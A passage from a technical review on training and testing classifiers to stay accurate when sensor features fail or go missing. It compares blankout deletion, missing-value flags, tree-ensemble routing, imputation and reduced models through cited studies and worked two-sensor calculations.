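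Some designs build this ability in. Abdelhack, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Modulation Layer to Increase Neural Network Robustness Against Data Quality Issues*, replaced the fixed weights of the first layer with weights that a small second network computes from the flags and the readings. They tested it on five tasks, three on outcomes after surgery, one on breast tumours and one on dementia, removing one to five whole features from the test data. Measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare outcomes, the new layer did best on four tasks, ahead of ordinary networks with flags appended and of XGBoost, a tree ensemble. On the tumours, copying missing values from another patient's record did better. Measured by AUC, the new layer did best on three tasks, and simple flags with average values filled in were best at predicting death within 30 days.

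Those networks had trained on data with missing values. Abdelhack and colleagues also trained on complete tumour data, where no missing-value flag was set, and found that the new layer still did better than appended flags or XGBoost after deletions. Several of the ten tumour features, such as radius, perimeter and area, measure nearly the same thing, which may explain why the layer worked without seeing missing values in training. Adding a second copy of the training data with 20% of the values deleted slowed the decline in performance when many features were missing.

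Transformers for tabular data, such as bank records, often use learned mask values. These networks turn each feature into a vector before combining the features, so a missing feature can have its own vector. *MaskTab* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one learned vector for values hidden during training and another for values that are really missing. The two vectors start out identical so that what the network learns from hidden values may carry over to missing ones. On a loan default data set, the learned vectors gave an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.863 for zeros and 0.838 for the feature's most frequent value. They also gave the lowest error of the three on a housing data set.

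These tests used data with values already missing in both training and use, so they do not measure robustness to new failures. They also suggest that having a learned vector for missing values matters more than having a separate one for each feature, which raised the AUC on the company's credit data only from 0.715 to 0.719. Each feature's name has its own vector in this design, so the network can identify the missing feature in both cases.

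Zheng and colleagues also pass each labelled example through the network twice, once with some values masked and once unchanged. They argue that a classifier trained only on artificially masked inputs would meet a different kind of input in use. For a system whose sensors will fail, that argument applies only to the inputs that will be complete. The unmasked pass has the same purpose as leaving some examples complete in the training step above.

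### The untrained flag

A failure flag that is 0 in every training example can be worse than no flag. Each first-layer unit adds v × m to its sum, where m is the flag and v is the unit's weight for it. The gradient for v is proportional to m, so v stays at its random starting value, apart from slight shrinkage if training penalizes large weights. When a sensor first fails in use, m becomes 1, which adds a random amount to every unit's sum. A learned mask vector that is never used in training has the same problem.

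This happened in *When Does Self-Supervised Pretraining Help Tabular Models?* (Mazrouei, 2026). The study first trained networks to reconstruct hidden values, which needs no labels, and then trained them to classify using 10% of the labels. During the first stage, it hid 30% of the values but left the flags for numeric features at 0. The tests then deleted values and set those flags to 1. For any numeric feature without real gaps in the training data, the tests therefore used a flag whose weights training had never adjusted. Mazrouei lists this as a limitation.

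On average over 14 data sets, the pretrained networks had a higher AUC after deletions than the same networks trained only to classify. The difference was 0.0245 when the tests deleted 30% of values at random, and 0.0418 when they deleted numeric values above each feature's 70th percentile. Neither difference was statistically significant after Mazrouei corrected for testing four hypotheses. For random deletion, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if pretraining had no effect) was 0.0295. This was the smallest of the four p-values, so the correction multiplied it by four, giving 0.118, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. The corrected p-value for the other test was 0.518.

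Much of the gain also comes from the four data sets with the largest differences. Without them, the average for high values falls from 0.0418 to 0.0018. The networks without pretraining were never trained on deleted values, so even a reliable difference could have come from exposure to deletions rather than from learning to reconstruct. The study doesn't include a comparison with random deletion added to their training, which would separate the two explanations.

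Mazrouei tried setting the flags correctly during pretraining, and the average AUC changed by only 0.0011. That test covered only the four data sets with real missing values, where training had already adjusted some of the flag weights. The result doesn't show the effect on features that were always present in training, which are the ones the fault affects. A simple safeguard is to count, before release, how many training examples have each flag set.

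### Random deletion in tabular networks

Lee, Kang and Kim (2025), in *MIRRAMS*, trained a Transformer for cases where the pattern of missing values changes after training. Their method deletes each feature with probability 0.2, on top of any gaps already in the data, and puts a learned vector in its place. The loss has three parts:

- the ordinary loss on the original example;
- the same loss on the copy with deletions;
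- a penalty if the prediction for that copy differs from the prediction for the original, counted only when the network is at least 95% confident about the original.

They compared it with eight other methods on ten data sets and averaged the results over three runs. The table gives the AUC of five of the methods when the chance of losing a value could depend on the values of other features.

| Method | Trained on complete data, tested on complete data | Trained on complete data, 30% missing in the test | Trained with 15% missing, 30% missing in the test |
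|---|---|---|---|
| MIRRAMS | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| SAINT (a Transformer) | 0.900 | 0.824 | 0.859 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.912 | 0.753 | 0.863 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.898 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.882 | 0.816 | 0.829 |

MIRRAMS had the best average in 16 of the 17 settings that Lee and colleagues report where feature values affect which entries are missing. The second column of results favors MIRRAMS because it was the only one of the five methods trained with added deletions. Once every method had trained with some missing values, its lead over XGBoost shrank from 0.123 to 0.012. Part of the remaining lead could come from the penalty on differing predictions. Leaving out that penalty lowered the AUC on complete data from 0.919 to 0.914, and leaving out the training loss on the copies with deletions lowered it to 0.908.

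The comparison provides little evidence about zero filling. It included a plain network that received zeros for missing values. On census data, this network had an AUC of only 0.512 with nothing missing, barely better than guessing, so its results can't show how zeros affect a good network.

Lee and colleagues varied the deletion rate on three of the data sets and found that some extra deletion usually raised the AUC, while too much lowered it. Their method is probably sensitive to excess deletion because the two parts of the loss that use deleted copies each have a weight of 15, against 1 for the original example. If the copies retain too little information, most of the training signal comes from cases that nobody could classify well. Lee and colleagues also argue, correctly, that random deletion at any positive rate can produce every pattern that might occur in use, but some patterns may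 be too rare in training to learn from, as Kurosawa's single remaining channel illustrates.

Sarafian and Aperstein (2025), in *Improving Deep Tabular Learning*, found low deletion rates best even when no features were missing at test time. Their network, RuleNet, also replaces deleted features with learned vectors. For each of eight data sets, an automatic search tried rates between 0 and 0.4, and the best were between about 0.03 and 0.13. On a large data set about forest types, high rates could reduce accuracy considerably. Switching off both deletion and dropout on hidden units raised the error on California house prices from 0.433 to 0.456 and lowered accuracy on the forest data from 97.6% to 97.5%, so deletion may account for only part of these differences.

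RuleNet can also delete features at prediction time, classifying several randomly masked copies of each input, averaging the results and using their spread to measure uncertainty. Sarafian and Aperstein reason that a network trained on masked inputs may do worse on complete ones, because training rarely included them. When sensors can fail, however, this masking adds to the losses. If 10% of features have already failed and the system masks 10% of the rest, 19% are missing, nearly twice the training rate. The spread also measures only how much the prediction depends on which features remain, so it can be small even when the prediction is wrong, because the network may give nearly the same wrong answer for every masked copy.

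### How tree ensembles route missing values

A decision tree classifies a case with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reading is above 0.5, and each answer sends the case down one of two branches. Gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain. These ensembles are among the strongest methods for tabular data, and several versions accept missing values without filling them in.

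XGBoost does this by giving each question a default direction. While building a tree, it tries sending all the training cases with a missing reading down one branch, then down the other, and keeps whichever direction gives the lower loss. If the training data are complete, both directions give the same loss, and a rule in the software picks one without using the data. The histogram-based version in scikit-learn, another common library, handles a feature that was never missing in training by sending cases that lack it down the branch that received more training cases.

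Either rule can turn an unknown reading into a definite answer. Suppose a tree splits on whether an alarm sensor reads above 0.5, and the "no" branch is the default. A sensor correctly reported as dead then counts as evidence that nothing is wrong. Boosting can multiply the error, because many trees may split on the same strong feature and all send the case down the wrong branch.

The results in *MIRRAMS* are consistent with this weakness. When XGBoost was trained without missing values and tested with them, its AUC fell by 0.158. Training with 15% of values missing recovered 0.110 of that. CatBoost and the random forest fell by only 0.059 and 0.066 respectively in the same test, and training with missing values helped them little. The size of the problem therefore depends on the method and its software, although Lee and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the routing rules.

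The usual remedy is to add copies of the training examples with some features marked as missing, using the same patterns as for a network. Standard tree software builds every tree from one fixed data set, so the engineer has to make the copies in advance. An example and its copies should all go on the same side of the training-validation split. Otherwise the validation set will contain near-duplicates of training examples, and the model will look better than it is.

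Many tree libraries can also train each tree on a random subset of the features. This spreads the ensemble's reliance over more features, much as feature bagging does for linear models, but the trees do not learn from it which branch to use when a reading is missing.

Default directions also work only if the missing value is still marked as missing when it reaches the software. If an earlier stage of the pipeline replaces it with zero, every tree treats the zero as a real measurement. Mazrouei's comparison of methods filled gaps with feature averages before passing the data to XGBoost and LightGBM, another boosting library, so neither could use its own routing. An engineer who relies on that routing has to preserve the missing mark from the sensor to the model and use the same mark in the training copies.

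## How blankout training differs from imputation

Imputation estimates a missing reading and leaves the classifier alone, while blankout training changes the classifier and leaves the gap at its fill value.

Both try to approximate the same ideal. Under squared loss, the best possible prediction for an incomplete input is the average label among all cases with the same surviving readings and the same deletion pattern:

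E[y | surviving readings, deletion pattern]

Each of d features can be present or missing, which gives 2ᵈ possible patterns. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats the ideal predictor as 2ᵈ separate functions, one for each pattern. With two sensors, there are four functions: one for when both work, one for each sensor working alone, and a constant for when neither works.

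A reduced model approximates one of these functions directly. The engineer removes the missing features from the training data and trains a separate classifier on the rest. Imputation keeps a single classifier and fills in each missing value. Mean imputation uses the feature's average in the training data, and regression imputation predicts the value from the observed features. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values, runs the classifier on each completed input and averages the predictions.

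When features are centred, replacing a missing value with zero is the same as mean imputation, because each feature's mean is zero. If a sensor fails, a classifier trained with blankout noise therefore receives the same input as one trained on complete data that uses mean imputation at test time. The difference is that the first classifier was trained on inputs with features set to zero.

### Two sensors with regression imputation

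In the earlier two-sensor example, ordinary training gave the weights (0.826, 0.092) and blankout training at q = 0.5 gave (0.761, 0.326). Both sensors have a mean of zero, so replacing a missing reading with zero is the same as mean imputation.

Regression imputation does better. When sensor 1 is missing, the best linear estimate of its reading is x₂/1.9, or 0.526x₂, because x₁x₂ averages 1 and x₂² averages 1.9. The ordinary classifier then gives the score

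0.826 × 0.526x₂ + 0.092x₂ = 0.526x₂

A reduced model trained on sensor 2 alone has the same weight, 1/1.9. When sensor 2 is missing, both methods give 0.909x₁. The table compares the average squared losses.

| Sensors working | Ordinary weights, zero filling | Blankout weights, zero filling | Ordinary weights, regression imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.083 | 0.161 | 0.083 |
| Sensor 1 only | 0.099 | 0.115 | 0.091 |
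| Sensor 2 only | 0.833 | 0.550 | 0.474 |
| Neither | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average, each failing half the time | 0.503 | 0.457 | 0.412 |

Imputation and the reduced models agree because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. Estimating the missing reading and then predicting therefore gives the same result as predicting directly from the remaining readings. Le Morvan and colleagues use this argument for outcomes that depend linearly on the features, and it also holds for least-squares fits like these.

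Imputation performs better because it adapts to which sensors have failed. Its effective weight on sensor 2 is 0.092 when both sensors work and 0.526 when sensor 1 has failed. Blankout training learns a single weight, 0.326, which is too large when both sensors work and too small when sensor 1 has failed.

The compromise is worse when failures are rare. If each sensor fails 10% of the time, the average loss is 0.161 for ordinary weights with zero filling, 0.156 for blankout at the matching rate and 0.128 for regression imputation. Blankout closes about half of the gap between zero filling and imputation at a failure rate of 50%, but only 13% at a rate of 10%, because most inputs are then complete and adjusting the weights for failures would increase the loss on them.

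This limitation comes from using a single set of linear weights, and a more flexible model can avoid it. The small network described earlier, which used flags to switch weights, also reached 0.412 with missing values simply set to zero.

In this example, the differences in loss also overstate the practical differences between the methods. If the noise is normal and the classifier guesses when both sensors are down, all three methods make the wrong decision about 16.2% of the time and, as before, only the size of the score improves.

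### What imputation needs

Regression imputation requires a signal that a feature is missing. If sensor 1 fails silently and reads zero, the system does not replace the zero with an estimate, and the average loss returns to 0.503. The blankout weights still give 0.457 because using them does not require knowing which sensor failed.

Imputation also depends on the relation between the sensors staying as it was in training. Suppose the noise in sensor 2 doubles, from a variance of 0.9 to 1.8. With sensor 1 missing, the loss is then 0.723 for imputation and 0.646 for the blankout weights. Imputation loses its advantage once the variance passes about 1.35, because it weights the remaining sensor so heavily. A reduced model has the same weakness. The risk is greatest when one cause can affect both sensors, such as heat that destroys one and degrades the other.

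Finally, imputation takes time. A search engine that drops a feature because the computation ran too long gains nothing from an estimate that takes just as long. Fast methods exist, however. If the training data supply each feature's mean μ and the covariances Σ between features, one formula covers every deletion pattern:

estimate = μ_m + Σ_mo Σ_oo⁻¹ (x_o − μ_o)

The subscripts m and o stand for the missing and observed features. Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, found this formula about a hundred times faster than missForest, which estimates each feature with a random forest. It was also more accurate on average when half of the values were missing. They had first transformed each continuous feature to follow a normal distribution, which may have helped the formula.

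### Reduced models in the nightmare setting

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared reduced models with imputation for classifiers trained on complete data. They built decision trees on 15 data sets, then deleted the features used in each tree's top two levels from every test case. These features are usually the most informative, so the test was severe.

Saar-Tsechansky and Provost compared reduced models with two kinds of imputation. Value imputation predicted each missing feature from the others. The method built into the tree program C4.5 instead sends a case down every branch when the feature being tested is missing, and weights the results by the share of training cases that took each branch. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.76% for reduced models, 8.73% for value imputation and 12.98% for C4.5's method, relative to accuracy with all features present. Reduced models did better than value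 imputation on 14 of the 15 data sets and better than C4.5's method on 13.

Their explanation is based on how well the remaining features predict the missing one. Suppose features A and B both always equal the class. A tree needs only one of them, so it may use A and leave B out. If A is missing, C4.5's method can only use how common each class is to make its prediction. Value imputation recovers A from B, and a reduced model uses B directly.

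Value imputation fails when the features are unrelated. In another of their examples, A equals 2 in 40% of cases and 1 or 3 in 30% each. Among cases with B = 1, 20% are negative if A is 2 and 90% otherwise. If A is missing from one of these cases, value imputation inserts A's most common value, 2, and predicts the positive class, which is right 38% of the time. Averaging over the branches predicts the negative class and is right 62% of the time.

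Two details weaken the case against imputation. When several features were missing at once, the imputation models themselves lacked inputs, and Saar-Tsechansky and Provost filled those with a mean or most common value. The formula with covariances avoids this by using only the features that are present. The gap also varied by classifier. Reduced models beat value imputation by an average of 5.4 percentage points for single trees but only 2.6 for logistic regression, although they did better on all 15 data sets with logistic regression. The two-sensor calculation would suggest a smaller gap for a linear score. None of the classifiers had been trained with deletions, so the results do not show how blankout training compares with either method.

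The objection to reduced models is that each deletion pattern needs its own model. Saar-Tsechansky and Provost suggest storing models for the most important patterns and using imputation for the rest. This combination beat imputation alone even with little storage. A linear classifier trained with squared loss doesn't need stored models, because the weights for any pattern can be computed from the averages S_ij and c_i defined earlier, restricted to the surviving features. Solving for these weights takes very little time with a few dozen features.

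In *Missing Features Reconstruction and Its Impact on Classification Accuracy*, Friedjungová, Vašata and Jiřina (2019) also trained on complete data and then removed whole features, up to half of them. They tried several imputation methods with six kinds of classifier on ten data sets. The best imputers were usually linear regression and MICE, which estimates each missing feature from the others in repeated rounds. Neural networks and boosted trees were less reliable. With half of the features removed, accuracy fell by less than 1% on a tumour data set and four generated ones, but by about 10% on two others, MAGIC and Ringnorm. The comparison did not include mean filling, so it is hard to tell how much of the resilience came from imputation and how much from redundant features, which would have helped any method.

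### Curved relationships

Regression imputation loses its guarantee when the outcome is not a linear function of the features. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) gives a one-feature example. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let y be x² plus noise. A model trained on complete data learns to predict x². If x is missing, mean imputation inserts 0.5 and the model predicts 0.25, but the average of x² is 1/3. Multiple imputation gets this right because it squares many plausible values and averages the results.

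Josse and colleagues prove that multiple imputation gives the ideal prediction for any relationship between the features and the label if the model is the best possible one for complete data and failures depend only on features that are never missing. Multiple imputation also requires the distribution of the missing features given the others, which is hard to estimate with hundreds of features, and each prediction requires many runs of the classifier.

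Estimating a missing feature from the others reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose y = x₁² + x₂², where the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If x₂ is missing, regression imputation replaces it with 0.5x₁. For every value of x₁, the resulting prediction is 0.75 too low on average, because it ignores the variance in x₂ that x₁ does not explain. Le Morvan and colleagues show that the error is small if either this unexplained variance or the curvature of the relationship is small. Nearly redundant sensors are therefore safe to impute, even for a nonlinear classifier.

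Imputation and blankout noise also fail in some of the same cases. In another example from Josse and colleagues, y averages x when x is present and 3x when it is missing. Imputing the mean gives a prediction of 0.5 instead of 1.5. A model trained with random deletion would make the same error, because the complete training data contain no case in which the outcome has tripled.

### When a constant is enough

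Mean imputation fails in the x² example because the model was trained only on complete data. A flexible model trained with deletions can learn to treat an input of exactly 0.5 as missing and output 1/3, while still outputting about 0.25 for 0.499 and 0.501. When x is continuous, real readings of exactly 0.5 almost never occur, so this exception doesn't reduce accuracy on observed values.

Josse and colleagues prove more generally that, given unlimited data, filling gaps with a constant leads to the ideal predictor if the same constant is used in training and at test time and the learning method can approximate any function. The features that can go missing must be continuous, and whether they go missing may depend only on features that are always present.

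The theorem assumes that values are missing in the same way in the training and test data. This is false in the nightmare setting, where features are deleted only at test time. Training with blankout noise makes the assumption true if the noise deletes features in the same way as they go missing at test time.

The theorem does not help linear classifiers, which cannot treat one value of a feature specially. It also does not apply to the alarm sensors, whose readings are 0 or 1 rather than continuous. For such features, Josse and colleagues recommend a separate "missing" category, which amounts to a flag.

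Le Morvan and colleagues extended the theorem to almost any smooth imputation function and any cause of missing data. With three features, complete cases fill a three-dimensional space. Imputing one feature from the other two puts the completed cases on a surface, imputing two puts them on a curve, and imputing all three puts them at a point. Surfaces for different missing features meet only along curves, which contain almost none of the cases. A sufficiently flexible model can therefore identify from the completed input alone which features were missing, and match the ideal predictor for that pattern.

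Imputing before training can require a lot of data, because the model has to jump in value at each surface. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that no continuous function is ideal on data completed by perfect regression imputation, unless the original relationship was already ideal there. In their simulations, with 50 features, half of the values missing and 100,000 training examples, an ordinary neural network trained on perfectly imputed data still came close to the ideal, so the jumps matter less than the proof suggests. Among methods that also had to learn the imputation, a network that learned imputation and prediction together did best. These tests all used regression on normally distributed data, which favours imputation.

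In experiments on real data, more accurate imputation usually improved predictions only slightly. Le Morvan and Varoquaux combined four imputation methods with three kinds of model on 19 real regression tasks, deleting 20% or 50% of the values at random from both training and test data. They scored both imputation and prediction by R², the share of variance explained. Raising the imputation R² by 0.1 usually raised the prediction R² by 0.01 or less. For XGBoost, the strongest model, switching from the worst imputation to the best raised the prediction R² by only about 0.0075.

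Imputation matters far more in the two-sensor example, where it lowers the average loss from 0.503 to 0.412. The main difference is that the benchmark models were trained on imputed data and could learn to compensate for poor estimates. An elaborate imputer is therefore much more useful to an engineer who has to keep a model trained only on complete data than to one who can retrain a flexible model with deletions, who has little to gain from it.

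Adding flags also improved predictions in the benchmark, even though values were missing completely at random and the flags held no information about the outcome. Le Morvan and Varoquaux suggest that flags make it easier for a model to learn the jumps. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the flags within each case, which kept the number of flags but changed their positions, and the two neural networks' predictions got worse.

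### Summing over missing inputs

A classifier can also average over all possible values of the missing features instead of estimating them. This requires a model of the joint probability of the features and the class. For each class, the classifier sums the joint probability over those values, then compares the totals.

This is easy in the two-sensor example because the sensors' errors are independent. With normal noise, the log odds of the positive class are 20x₁ + 2.22x₂, with a separate term for each sensor. Summing over the possible readings of sensor 1 removes the first term, as does replacing its reading with zero. A logistic regression with these weights would therefore give correct probabilities for every deletion pattern, without blankout training or imputation. If the sensors shared errors, fixed weights would no longer do this, because the right weight for each sensor would depend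 on whether the other was present.

In most joint models, summing over the possible values of the missing features is too slow. A sum-product network avoids this by building a complicated distribution from simple ones using only weighted sums and products, arranged so that setting a missing feature's part of the calculation to 1 removes that feature. One pass through the network then gives the exact sum.

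Peharz, Trapp and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Deep Learning using Random Sum-Product Networks*, tested this on MNIST digits by discarding random pixels from the test images. Their best compromise was 97.58% accurate with no pixels missing, compared with 98.32% for an ordinary neural network in a separate test. It had a very large advantage when more than 60% of the pixels were missing.

The advantage came from how Peharz and colleagues trained the sum-product network. Their training objective gave 80% of the weight to modelling the images and 20% to predicting the class. When they trained it only for prediction, it was about as vulnerable as the ordinary network. It still summed over the missing pixels exactly, but that helps little when the network models the images poorly.

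The ordinary network is a weak proxy for blankout training. Peharz and colleagues tried several rates of input dropout when choosing its settings, but they did not tune the rate separately for each level of missing pixels, whereas van der Maaten and colleagues did in their MNIST test. So it is unknown how well a network trained for heavy deletion would have done.

### Margins over the features that are present

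In *Max-Margin Classification of Data with Absent Features* (2008), Gal Chechik and colleagues proposed a way to train max-margin classifiers, such as SVMs, without filling in missing features. A standard SVM computes a training example's distance from the boundary between the classes by dividing its margin by the length of the weight vector. Their method computes that length separately for each example, using only the weights of the features the example has.

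A linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and no bias has a weight vector of length 5. A positive example that has a value of 1 for the first feature and lacks the second feature gets a score of 3. Filling in zero for the second feature puts the example at a distance of 3/5, or 0.6, from the decision boundary. Using only the first weight gives a distance of 3/3, or 1. Filling in zero therefore makes the example look closer to the boundary than it is, and training would adjust the weights to fix a nonexistent problem.

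Chechik and colleagues intended their method for features that do not exist for some cases, rather than readings lost to a fault. If the training data are complete, every example uses the full length of the weight vector and the method reduces to an ordinary SVM. It can help in the nightmare setting only if something like blankout noise first creates gaps in the training data. It also produces one set of weights for all patterns of missing features, a limitation it shares with blankout training for a linear classifier.

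### Imputing during blankout training

Imputation and blankout training can be combined. The engineer first fits the imputer on the complete training data, then follows the training step described earlier for neural networks, except that the imputer's estimate replaces each deleted value whose failure the live system would detect. If the system would not detect the failure, the silent fill value stays and the flag remains at 0.

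A classifier trained on imputed values learns how much to rely on them. The imputer must be the same one the live system uses, with the same settings. A flexible imputer may have memorized the readings it is used to restore, so its estimates would be more accurate in training than in use, and the classifier would learn to rely on them too much. Dividing the training data into parts, and imputing each part with an imputer fitted on the others, prevents this.

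In the two-sensor example, the combination changes nothing if the system detects every failure, since the ordinary weights are already best for imputed inputs. It helps when some failures go undetected. Suppose only sensor 1 can fail, it fails half the time, and the system detects half of these failures.

| Method | Average squared loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary weights, zero filling | 0.458 |
| Ordinary weights, imputation when flagged | 0.368 |
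| Blankout weights, zero filling | 0.340 |
| Blankout training with imputation when flagged | 0.328 |

The combined method has weights of (0.614, 0.284). It gives up some accuracy on complete inputs to limit the damage from undetected failures, and still benefits from imputation when the system detects a failure. If the system detected every failure, imputation alone would have a loss of 0.278, so better fault detection would help more here than any change in training.

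Recent designs combine these elements differently. *SHIFT* (2026), a model that predicts patients' survival from genomic data, randomly deletes features during training and flags missing ones, but does not impute them at test time. For each patient, it draws the number of deleted features uniformly from zero to half the total, so training covers light and heavy losses equally often. *Integrated Imputation-Classification for Supervised Learning with Missing Data* (2026) combines imputation and classification in one model and trains it on both complete and incomplete cases, so it can classify either.

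*When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?* (2026) trains a classifier on each candidate imputer's output and picks the imputer whose classifier does best on validation data. This is a better criterion than how closely the estimates match the true readings, because an accurate estimate of an uninformative feature doesn't help the classifier. For sensor failures, the validation data need the same deletions as the training data. One of the study's settings has missing values in training but none in use, which is the opposite of the nightmare setting.

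*No Modality Left Behind* (2025) compares the main alternatives on medical data in which whole modalities can be missing: a new method that generates a model to suit the available inputs, training on complete records only, random deletion with zero filling, and imputation of the missing modalities' learned features. The new method could provide the benefit of reduced models without storing one for each pattern of missing inputs. The older methods are harder to compare because training on complete records discards every patient with a gap, while random deletion uses all patients. Any advantage for random deletion would therefore come partly from the additional patients. A fair test for the nightmare setting would start every method from the same complete records.

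## Choosing the blankout rate and testing the classifier

If the classifier must handle sensor failures, the blankout rate q should match the failure rate r in the logs, so that features are missing as often in training as in use. The two-sensor example, where sensor 1 is much better than sensor 2, shows how a mismatch raises the loss. The table gives the average squared loss when each sensor fails independently with probability r.

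| Blankout rate in training | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.083 | 0.161 | 0.503 |
| 0.1 | 0.087 | 0.156 | 0.482 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.200 | 0.457 |

When sensors fail 10% of the time (r = 0.1), training with a matching blankout rate lowers the loss by only 0.005 compared with ordinary training, while training with a rate of 0.5 raises it by about 0.04. The classifier trained at 0.5 does better than ordinary training only if sensors fail more than about 23% of the time. Using 0.5 because it is the default in PyTorch's dropout layer could therefore give worse results than ignoring failures.

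Logs often show a range of rates. Suppose r is 0.1 in half of the months and 0.5 in the others. Training at 0.1 then gives an average loss of 0.319, and training at 0.5 gives 0.328. Choosing 0.1 or 0.5 with equal probability for each training example gives 0.314.

A low rate also prepares a classifier poorly for losing many features. *Multi-Station WiFi CSI Sensing Framework Robust to Station-wise Feature Missingness* (2026) tested several rates for a system that senses its surroundings using WiFi signals at several stations. A rate of 0.1 did worse when only one station was left, and 0.5 was a good compromise on that data set. With three stations, for example, a rate of 0.1 leaves only one station in 2.7% of training examples, compared with 37.5% at 0.5. The higher rate is worth using only if such heavy losses occur in practice.

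### Rates that reduce overfitting

Blankout can also be used only to reduce overfitting, and the best rate then does not depend on how often features fail. In the 2014 experiments of van der Maaten and colleagues, a rate of about 0.8 to 0.9 worked best on Amazon reviews and cut errors by up to 22%, but error rose steeply above 0.9. They suggest that heavy deletion helped because few words in a review express an opinion, and deletion makes the classifier less sensitive to the rest. On 3,190 DNA sequences, the best rates were between 0.15 and 0.4, and errors fell by about 15%. The test inputs were complete in both cases, so a best rate of 0.9 does not imply that 90% of the words will be missing at test time.

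The two purposes of blankout noise, preparing for deleted features and reducing overfitting, overlap when training data are scarce. In the two-sensor example, q = r is exactly right because the calculation uses the true averages. A small training set can only estimate those averages, so deleting features somewhat more often than r may improve accuracy overall by reducing overfitting. The search for q should therefore start at the measured failure rate, and validation data with realistic deletions should determine the final value.

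### Tuning one classifier for every level of loss

In the classic experiments, by contrast, Globerson and Roweis tuned FDROP separately for each level of deletion, and van der Maaten and colleagues did the same for MCF, using validation images with the same deletions as the test images. Each point on their curves therefore comes from a different classifier.

In the table above, picking the best classifier for each failure rate gives losses of 0.083, 0.156 and 0.457, but no single classifier achieves all three. The published curves show the losses possible when the engineer knows the failure rate in advance. A camera that has no dead pixels this year and a hundred next year must use the same classifier in both years, unless the system can detect the damage and switch.

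The engineer also cannot use the number of deletions in the log as FDROP's cap K. In the earlier digit test, the best K for 50 random deletions was only 25.

A better approach is to tune the blankout rate once, on validation data that contain complete inputs and each failure pattern in the proportions expected in use. Complete inputs alone are not enough, because an automatic search on clean data would choose the weakest corruption available and end up close to ordinary training, as Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*.

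Their own remedy has a flaw, however. To tune adversarial training, they minimized the clean error divided by R, where R is the geometric mean of (clean error / corrupted error) over seven test faults. They intended this score to reward both accuracy on clean data and stability under faults, but the clean error cancels:

clean error / R = geometric mean of the corrupted errors

Complete inputs count only if they enter the score as a condition of their own, weighted by how often they occur.

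### The test procedure

The final test comes after the settings are fixed and uses data held out from training and tuning. Every deletion should replace the feature's value with the live system's fill value, at the point where the real failure would occur.

1. Measure the clean error, the error on complete inputs.
2. Remove each sensor alone, together with every feature that the software computes from it.
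3. Remove each group of sensors that can fail together.
4. Delete features at random at several rates, from zero to well above the highest rate in the logs, and repeat each rate with many masks.
5. Search the validation data for the most harmful pattern of each size, then measure its effect on the test data.
6. Check in each of these conditions whether the classifier's probabilities are still accurate.
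7. Apply the rule for declining to predict, chosen on validation data, and report how many cases it declines.

The first and fourth steps give the deletion curve, a plot of error against the share of features deleted. An average curve can hide large differences between sensors. With one sensor missing, the ordinary two-sensor classifier has an average loss of 0.466, but the loss is 0.099 or 0.833 depending on which sensor failed. The curve should show the spread across masks as well as the average.

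Drawing a new mask for each test case would hide this spread, because each result would combine many patterns of missing features. *A Sparsity Analysis of Traffic Forecasting Architectures* instead removes the same sensors throughout the test set and repeats the test with other randomly chosen sensors, a method that suits long outages.

The fifth step requires a search because simple rankings of features can miss the most harmful deletions. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) ranked features by their correlation with the outcome and removed them in order, starting with either the most or the least relevant. Across their data sets, the summed correlation of the removed features correlated at 0.74 with the loss of performance. But in the earlier example, where y = 3x₁ + x₂ + noise and x₂ = −3x₁ + noise, x₁ has no correlation with y. It would seem harmless to delete if features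 were ranked by correlation, yet losing it raises the error from 1 to 10.

With 20 features, there are only 1,350 ways to lose up to three of them, so a computer can try them all. For larger problems, a greedy search repeatedly removes the feature whose loss does the most harm. It can overlook two copies of the same feature, since removing either copy alone does nothing. Starting further searches from each known group of sensors reduces this risk. The search should use validation data because the worst of thousands of patterns will look bad partly by chance, so its error on the data used to find it would be an overestimate.

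### Comparing methods

The comparison should include ordinary training, imputation and reduced models, all tested with the same deletions on the same cases. Reduced models are useful even if they are impractical to deploy, because they show how much of the damage is unavoidable. In the two-sensor example, comparing against a reduced model shows that blankout at q = 0.5 removes about four fifths of the avoidable loss when sensor 1 is missing. Cheng and colleagues also trained models on the remaining features for this purpose.

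Testing every pattern of missing data on the same cases prevents differences between patients from looking like effects of the missing data. *Privileged On-Policy Distillation for Calibrated Alzheimer's Diagnosis With Missing Modalities* (2026) tests all seven combinations of three kinds of patient data. For each combination, it takes the visits that have all the data in that combination and hides the rest. It also tests each visit with the data that doctors collected, which shows how well the methods handle real gaps. It compares the methods fairly within each combination, but different combinations can involve different visits. When all test cases are complete, every pattern can be tested on all of them.

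Another useful comparison keeps the trained model fixed and changes only what replaces the missing data. *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* did this with a traffic model trained on masked inputs. When every sensor in the group subject to failure was out, using averages instead of estimates of the missing sensors' internal representations raised the error by 31% to 38% on three data sets, so masked training alone did not make the model immune to failures. The two versions should give identical results when no data is missing, and they did. Checking this is a good way to find errors in the test software.

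The methods being compared should also get equal engineering effort, which is why Kurosawa gave every network the same sensor dropout. The same dropout rate can still suit one design better than another, so giving each method the same number of tuning trials is fairer when computing time allows.

Results vary with the choice of test cases, the masks and the random initialization of training. The Alzheimer's study trains each method 15 times and counts a difference as significant only if two tests agree. One test compares the 15 runs, and the other uses the bootstrap, drawing 2,000 new samples of the participants and keeping each person's visits together because they are not independent. For sensor data, the same reasoning suggests resampling whole days or whole outages. Brandt and colleagues used a single random seed and resampled only the test set, so their intervals do not show how much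 results would vary between training runs.

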